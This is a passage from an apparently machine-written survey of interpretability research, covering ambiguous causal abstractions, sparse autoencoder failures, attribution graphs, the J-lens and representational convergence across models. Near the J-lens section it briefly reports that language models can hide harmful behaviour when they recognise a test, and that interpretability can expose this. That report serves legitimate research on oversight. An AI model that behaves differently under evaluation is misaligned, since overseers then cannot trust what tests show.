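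As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping from an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, so they overstate the disagreement for someone who only wants to know the algorithm. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. The number of explanations per gate fell as the network had to compute more logic gates at once, but only up to four gates. Harder tasks may therefore reduce the number of explanations, but a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from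 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not always leave only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which a network copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the behaviour, so two explanations tie for simplest. Intervening on single nodes rules out both. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A in the same way. This leaves the correct explanation, which includes both nodes. Some of the ambiguity in larger networks may also come from tests that are too weak.

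*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports an audit of 50 networks, including 20 with a planted abstraction. It proves that whatever abstraction an auditor reports from observation alone, and however many records she has, some network consistent with those records will violate the abstraction's predictions on at least 36 per cent of the interventions considered. If she can also intervene, every candidate abstraction that survives her tests predicts the results of all these interventions, provided the network's true abstraction is among her 64 candidates. That condition is easy to meet when the experimenter planted the abstraction, but nobody knows how to guarantee it for an ordinary network.

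Evidence from language models is less complete because nobody can enumerate every possible explanation of these models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three model families. It found that alternative explanations were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when confidence was high.

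Networks that behave identically can still differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that track, with perfect accuracy, whether they have seen an odd number of 1s. A group of units counted as carrying the answer if swaps succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The smallest such group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation that is correct for one network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

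### Why an unrestricted map fits anything

Sutter and colleagues showed that the ambiguity becomes total if the alignment map can take any invertible form. Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer;
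- the network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network on every interchange intervention, given a suitable map.

For example, suppose a network reports whether two bits match, and someone proposes that it stores the first bit as a variable V and then compares V with the second bit. Even if the network doesn't work this way, each input produces its own pattern of activations, so a flexible map can recover the whole input from the pattern. The map can then translate each pattern into two coordinates, V and a label for the input, so that 00 becomes (0, "00") and 11 becomes (1, "11").

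If the base is 00 and the source is 11, swapping V gives (1, "00"). The algorithm then compares 1 with 0 and outputs "different". No input produces (1, "00"), so the map can translate it back into any unused pattern that makes the network output "different". The same method works for every other swap. The test succeeds because the map contains a table of the correct outputs, so passing it doesn't show how the network computes them.

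Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice by replacing the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network. On the task of comparing pairs, accuracy no longer dropped at the third layer, which removed the evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. They also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights. The algorithm that copies the first item still scored about 50 per cent, but they attribute this to the limited capacity of their map, since the information appears to be present in the network.

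They repeated the experiment on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each sentence, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. For example, "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network can do the task. This experimental result is more worrying than the theorem, since these networks contained no algorithm to find.

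Philosophers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recall the "triviality arguments" against early accounts of what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Those accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to the program's, and critics concluded that far too many systems would qualify. Researchers can now study this problem experimentally in neural networks by training an overly permissive mapping and measuring how well it scores.

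### Testing the map and charging for it

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, so testing generalisation is a natural safeguard. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible maps passed the usual test on held-out examples, including for untrained models. But when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, accuracy was low. Testing on a random share of the data is therefore not enough, and nobody has said how much the test inputs must differ from the training inputs.

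Another safeguard is to penalise complex maps. Researchers who used probes debated the same idea for years. According to Sutter and colleagues, they tried limiting the probe's ability to memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and choosing the probe with the shortest description, but never settled on one answer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies description length to whole explanations, adding the bits needed to describe a model's parts to the bits needed to describe what they mean. A table of answers would take many bits to describe on this measure. The researcher must still decide how many extra bits a gain in accuracy justifies, and causal abstraction does not specify that number.

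*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends checking that each high-level variable has a separate group of low-level variables, testing whether the ignored parts have any influence, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these checks reduce the problem but do not remove it.

### Linear maps can be fooled too

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, usually rotations. A linear map cannot store an arbitrary table of answers. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively encouraging but could not justify the intuition. They also cite evidence that some concepts have a more complicated form. For example, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle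 and numbers along a helix.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) claims to prove that, for two common activation functions, minimal networks that solve the same hard task are related by a linear map. This would help explain why separately trained networks often match after a linear transformation. But the result relates two networks to each other, not a network to an algorithm. It also applies to minimal networks, and large trained networks usually have far more neurons than they need.

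*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. The experiment tested a rule under which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". No competent language model follows this rule, but a model may have one direction in its activations that separates male from female subjects and an unrelated direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

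Suppose the gender coordinate, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The verb coordinate, n, is −1 for both, and the model produces a plural verb when n is positive. A linear map can translate (g, n) into (g, n − g), so a sentence about a man becomes (−1, 0) and one about a woman becomes (1, −2). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's gives (1, 0), which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1. The verb becomes plural because the map mixed gender into the second coordinate, but the result looks as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

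A rotation is safer in this example but not in general. Swapping along a single rotated direction can raise n by at most 1, which takes it only to the boundary at 0. If the gender coordinates were −2 and 2, a rotation could raise n by 2 and make the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues prove versions of the result for both kinds of map, with stricter conditions for rotations. In the model Pythia-1b, they produced a strong effect by combining the rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits the maps differently, using linear maps that cannot magnify activations, but also notes that alignments are not unique.

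Nobody would believe the rule about verbs, but people could be misled by an explanation that sounds reasonable. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark had proposed that language models might do the same. A search using rotations found no variable for the carry in Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model that gets these sums right more than 99 per cent of the time, but a search using the slightly more flexible map seemed to find one. Replacing the value of this supposed variable with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the carrying algorithm predicts.

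Several checks suggest that this variable is spurious. Removing the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12 per cent on average. This is not proof, because the drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest and language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same method could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible addition algorithm would do. When Sutter and colleagues plotted the two coordinates, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could line up for subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform.

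Their finding extends an earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues had shown that an intervention can succeed by activating a normally dormant direction, and called this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions that have no effect on the output by themselves does not automatically make an intervention unfaithful. Parasite features are harder to defend on these grounds, because both directions can be active in normal use and lack only a connection to each other.

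### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues ask whether having several valid explanations of a network is a problem. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. If an engineer only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough.

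This reply works if the rival explanations agree in every situation that matters. Mathematically equivalent versions of mechanics always do, but explanations of a network may agree only on the interventions that somebody has tried. An engineer who wants to retarget an AI's search, as Wentworth proposes, would rely on her explanation after changing the network and in situations she has not tested. She therefore needs either a single explanation or evidence that the remaining ones agree about her planned change.

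In controlled experiments, researchers can confirm a proposed abstraction and reject many bad ones, especially when they can intervene on every part of a small network. To choose one from those that remain, they have to add a constraint, such as linearity, a short description or success on unfamiliar inputs. Linearity already assumes something about how networks store information, which is part of what researchers hoped to learn from the experiments. A theory that predicted the form of a network's concepts would provide an independent reason for the constraint. Shai and colleagues' theory did this for belief states, but it requires a known source of data.

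## Observation: the search for units of meaning inside large language models

No one has a list of the correct units of meaning inside a large language model, so researchers have to look for them directly and then judge what they find. They began with single neurons, but many of these turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

### More concepts than neurons

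The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap a little.

For example, the activations of two neurons form a plane, in which three concepts can have directions 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to B and C, so neither has a single meaning. If only A is present, the reading along A's direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. If A and B are both present, the readings along A and B are only 0.5 each. So the scheme works well only when few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language because most topics are absent from most sentences.

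If superposition is the right explanation, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons, and should expect more directions than neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for them. It turns an activation x into a list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions weighted by those strengths. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, S(f) is a penalty for using many or strong features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, a rule called TopK. One autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 49,152 features for activations of 768 numbers, and uses about 42 features at a time.

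Many of the features match things people recognise, such as a chemical element or a type of computer code. But the formula rewards only rebuilding the activation accurately from few features. It has no term for meaning or for what the network does with the activation afterwards.

### Bigger dictionaries and compound features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find such a set.

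To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. If the smaller autoencoder then reconstructs activations more accurately, the added feature carries information that the smaller one lacked. For GPT-2 small, 657 features in a dictionary of 1,536 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of these 657 features responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

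Other features in the larger dictionaries combine features from the smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features represents a blue square with two of them, whereas a dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, including "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, although they add no information.

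Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

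This is good evidence that many features are compound, but weaker evidence about what the basic units are. The parts account for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the second autoencoder, like the first, is trained to use few active features at a time, so its parts might be compound too.

### Features with unexpected exceptions

A broad feature often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for tokens (words or pieces of words) that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. This splitting does little harm, because a researcher can easily find both features and use them together.

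Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome effect, which they call *absorption*. An autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It responded to most such words but not to "short", which had its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction, but the feature was about five times as strong, so it supplied roughly the usual amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but removing only the part of the feature outside the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

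This happens because the training formula penalises the total strength of the active features. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The word "short" contributes p + c to the activation. Two separate features can rebuild this with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along p + c needs a strength of only √2 (about 1.41). Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the merged feature incurs a smaller penalty as long as the "starts with S" feature does not activate on that word.

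Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and no setting removed it.

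The penalty applies to "starts with S" even when "short" already implies it. A penalty measured in bits would not count the first letter again, because the word "short" already determines it. Condensation's conditioned score makes a similar reduction when one latent's scope contains another's. A theory of abstraction might therefore suggest a better penalty, although that would not guarantee a better dictionary in practice.

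Chanin and colleagues could also check their results, because anyone can tell which words start with S. An engineer relying on a feature to detect deception would have no such list of correct answers, and might not notice when the feature failed to activate.

### The same data with a different starting point

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximise the average similarity between pairs. They counted a pair as shared if its two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction, in both the weights that detect the feature and the direction that rebuilds it.

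Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, shared 42 per cent of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language, but the most similar feature in another run responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

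The overlap depends on the training setup. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was also higher for autoencoders with the older penalty on total activation strength than for those with TopK. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90 per cent of features matched, though with smaller dictionaries. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. But features that match across runs aren't necessarily correct. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in autoencoders with the older penalty too, so separate runs could produce the same error.

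Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic test, separate runs could recover the same low-dimensional *subspace*, such as a plane, but divide it into different features.

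For example, suppose one autoencoder covers a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another uses the same directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its nearest counterparts, so by Paulo and Belrose's rule the two autoencoders share no features. Yet both can reconstruct any point in the plane, so they preserve the same information and differ only in how they divide it into features.

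### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers often score a dictionary by having one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on anything the network has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights.

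In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. In a control, a trained model received random noise in place of each token, and the descriptions then did little better than chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models.

A random network can produce readable features because it passes on structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z records which concepts are present, with most entries zero, and D gives each concept a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same z but new directions. An autoencoder can still find the concepts, although the network has computed nothing useful.

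The features did differ, however. Those from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the score is a poor test, but do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned concepts. Their random networks, like the untrained Pythia models that passed Sutter and colleagues' interchange tests, show why an interpretation method needs a baseline with nothing to interpret.

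### Tracing the steps of an answer

Imperfect features can still help explain particular answers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a method that follows a computation from one feature to the next. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a network's neuron layers instead of rebuilding its own input. Replacing those layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* made of more readable parts.

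For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement had ten million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back in, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions in the text. The effect of one feature on the next is then linear, and they can draw it as an arrow in an *attribution graph*.

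For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features for producing the word's first letter, and these led to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" had almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences attention, which the method does not explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

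Because the researchers add the errors back in, a matching output is no evidence that the original model works in the same way. To test whether it does, they altered features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions, which were generally right about the kind of effect, with some deviations. The graphs are also hard to read. Keeping only the most important parts cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20 per cent, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

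Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they chose to present were successes. That is a real achievement for a method with no known correct explanations to check against. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. But an engineer who needs to know what a model will do on an unfamiliar prompt cannot count on getting a usable explanation.

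### Taking apart the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders learn from a network's activations on a body of text, so their features partly reflect which things occur together in that text. Another approach is to decompose the network's weights into a sum of simpler parts, W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ. The aim is to find parts such that, on any one input, a researcher could remove most of them and get nearly the same output.

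Decomposing a network's weights gives a reason to separate some concepts that a sparsity penalty on activations would merge. Suppose a network has one mechanism for colour and another for shape. An autoencoder can represent a blue square with one feature or two. But removing the weights for colour would affect how the network handles coloured objects of every shape, so a decomposition of the weights should separate the two mechanisms. Researchers still have to choose what counts as a simple part and how much error to allow, and different choices could again give different parts.

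### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. This method takes its list of units from the model's vocabulary and searches for activations that make the model more likely to use a particular word.

A transformer passes a long vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. Let h be this vector at some middle layer, and h_final the vector at the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. The lens uses the matrix

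J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

which gives the average effect of a small change in h on the final vector, at the same position in the text or a later one. The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts, so that the result would reflect a general readiness to use a word and not its role in one context. Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

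When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. Swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote neither.

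The researchers define the *J-space* as all the activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of a model's activations in this space accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variance.

To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they split the recorded activations for many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then repeated the swaps using each part separately, scaled to the same size. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space at later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

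The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so intervening on them is bound to change what the model says to some extent. The effect of suppressing the J-space is more informative, because the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. The researchers also report that removing signs that the model had recognised a test, such as "fake" and "fictional", can reveal harmful behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden.

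But much of what the model uses lies outside the J-space. When the next word in a passage had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The method finds useful units, but because it starts from a list of human words, it cannot show whether the model has important concepts that people have no word for.

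### A missing theory or the wrong expectation

Wentworth's argument about choosing an ontology fits much of this evidence. Researchers chose sparsity because it was easy to train for, and the autoencoders merged or split concepts when that lowered the sparsity penalty. The researchers had no theory of which units to expect, so they learned about each failure only after somebody devised a test for it.

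The other reading is that no single set of units is best. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task, though they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide activations, not as a list of the features a model uses. Someone studying spelling may want a single feature for the letter L, while someone studying capital letters will want separate features for upper and lower case. The J-lens gives this reading some support, since restricting the search to what a model can put into words led to progress.

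Differences between tasks could explain why people prefer dictionaries of different sizes, but not why the autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose compared disagreed, since those had the same task, data and training formula. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that the formula doesn't favour any one way of dividing some subspaces, and that many of the unstable features hardly matter. Absorption is also hard to explain by differences between tasks, because a "starts with S" feature that omits "short" works poorly for almost any purpose. These failures show that sparsity is an inadequate criterion, but they don't show that a better one would yield a single set of units for every task.

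An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers would take one model and several tasks, such as detecting deception, removing dangerous knowledge and explaining arithmetic. For each task, they would search for the units that work best, using several random starts and methods with different training objectives. They would test the units by intervening on the model as it processes unfamiliar inputs, and would hold back some tasks until the end.

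If there is a general theory still to be found, the best units for different tasks should largely coincide, and units chosen using some tasks should do nearly as well on other tasks as units fitted to those other tasks. If useful units depend on the task, separate searches should find similar units for the same task but different units for different tasks, and any shared set should do clearly worse than units fitted to each task. If searches for the same task find different units, the model may have no clean units for that task, or several sets that work equally well.

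Agreement between methods counts as evidence only if the methods are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same random seed. They think another team's positive results in matching features between neighbouring layers in that collection probably depended on the shared seed.

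## Observation: whether different systems arrive at the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement between systems that differ far more than two autoencoders trained on one model, such as a network that learns only from photographs and another that learns only from text. Their tasks differ, but both kinds of data come from the same world. If the world largely determines which concepts are useful, the two networks should organise it in similar ways, and more capable networks should agree more closely.

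In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The shadows correspond to the images and text used to train the networks.

### Comparing neighbours

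A vision model and a language model have no coordinates in common, so Huh and colleagues compared which items lie close together in each model. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two models share. If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, that item scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues tried every combination of layers and kept the highest score.

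The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision models were trained on images alone, while CLIP was trained on images paired with text. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the vision models, and CLIP agreed most with the language models, as its training would suggest. Scores reached only 0.16, which is about sixteen times the chance level but still means the models disagreed about more than eight neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this gap is noise or a major difference.

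They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. Under ideal conditions, the similarity that such a network assigns to them is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If cats and sofas appear together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log₂ 8 = 3. If every event has exactly one image and one description, the descriptions occur together as often as the images do, so both networks learn the same similarities.

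Real images and text do not match one-to-one. A sentence cannot convey everything about a solar eclipse, and a photograph cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues expected such gaps to limit agreement, and found that more detailed captions increased it. They also warned that special-purpose systems might not converge, and that researchers trying to imitate human thinking may be causing some of the convergence.

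### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures without having more similar representations. When a model uses many coordinates per item, unrelated points all end up roughly the same distance apart, so the tables of similarities from any two such models look alike. This raises scores on measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so searching for the best-matching layers gives them more chances of a high score.

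Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search over layers. Let τ be the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed. A real score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on distances or the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

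You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that joins all the items, and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this overlap also generally rose with model size. The trend flattened as they required the shared links to have more similar lengths in both models, but this requirement was severe, since at the middle setting a 2 per cent mismatch in length cuts a link's weight from 1 to about 0.14.

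In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in both revisions. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but did not clearly increase with model size.

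Calibrating CKA has a different problem, because the threshold follows the layers where chance agreement is highest, and this chance agreement can grow with model size faster than the score does. In the LLaMA family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four language-model families they tried. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

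Neighbour overlap is not entirely reliable either. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, its trend with model size was 0.84 when Shi and colleagues trimmed extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done, but −0.92 without trimming. Two of the four model families also had only three sizes, too few to establish a trend statistically.

### More pictures, finer distinctions

With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. In a larger collection, the two models can make sensible but different matches. A vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car.

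For one pairing of a vision model with a language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items as neighbours (150,000 out of 15 million), agreement between vision and language stayed about the same as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the original experiment had measured agreement about broad groups.

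Shi and colleagues accept that much of this fall comes from making a finer comparison. In their own test, each doubling of the collection cut the overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14 per cent between two vision models, and by less than 1 per cent between two copies of a language model trained from different random starts. Agreement at this finer level therefore depends heavily on how much the two systems already have in common.

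The missing detail might be due to short captions, so Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, where the correlation between the two models' distances was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between two good vision models. Within single categories of image, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent, so the models do not simply agree on coarse distinctions and disagree on fine ones.

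They also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. The trend partly held when they measured ability by text prediction and common sense, but agreement with vision models stopped rising with scores on reasoning tests. They kept the vision models fixed, so the test does not show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse structure but are not converging on one representation. This counts against the Platonic hypothesis more than against Wentworth's. His hypothesis requires agreement about the concepts themselves, and two minds can both have the concept of a car while disagreeing about which cars are most alike. The stable overlap among broad groups is at least consistent with agreement about concepts.

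### Translating without a dictionary

Models that process the same kind of data can represent it similarly enough that one model's representations can be translated into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a method for doing this with text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its training data includes no passage encoded by both models. It learns to map both sets of embeddings into a shared space, much as one could match two unlabelled maps of a country by the shape of the coast.

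The translated embedding was closest to the correct passage's embedding 99 per cent of the time in one test and 95 per cent in another. Two simpler methods almost never found the correct passage, and on average ranked it below thousands of others. Matching the encoders without any pairs would be impossible if their arrangements had nothing in common, so this is stronger evidence than a score of 0.16. But both encoders process text written by people. The method also translates whole passages, so its success does not establish that the encoders divide a passage's meaning into the same parts.

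### Comparing models with people

Huh and colleagues used colour to compare models with human perception. They compared a standard colour space, designed so that equal numerical changes look equally large to people, with arrangements of colours derived from which pixels occur together in photographs and from language models trained on text. The arrangements were all roughly alike, so a language model can recover something about how colours look without seeing any. But it learned this from text written by people who can see, so the result does not show that a mind without human sources would arrange colours in the same way.

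Networks trained on images also resemble the brain's visual system to some extent. Huh and colleagues attribute this partly to shared tasks, since people train networks to recognise and separate objects, which human vision evolved to do. They also cite evidence that the training data have a large effect. Similar tasks or data could therefore produce the resemblance even if other concepts would fit the world equally well.

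*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how language models and people trade compression for meaning in everyday categories. Two systems might both class robins and penguins as birds, but one might keep much more detail about why a robin is more typical. A test that only checks which items belong together would miss this difference.

### Same geometry, different concepts

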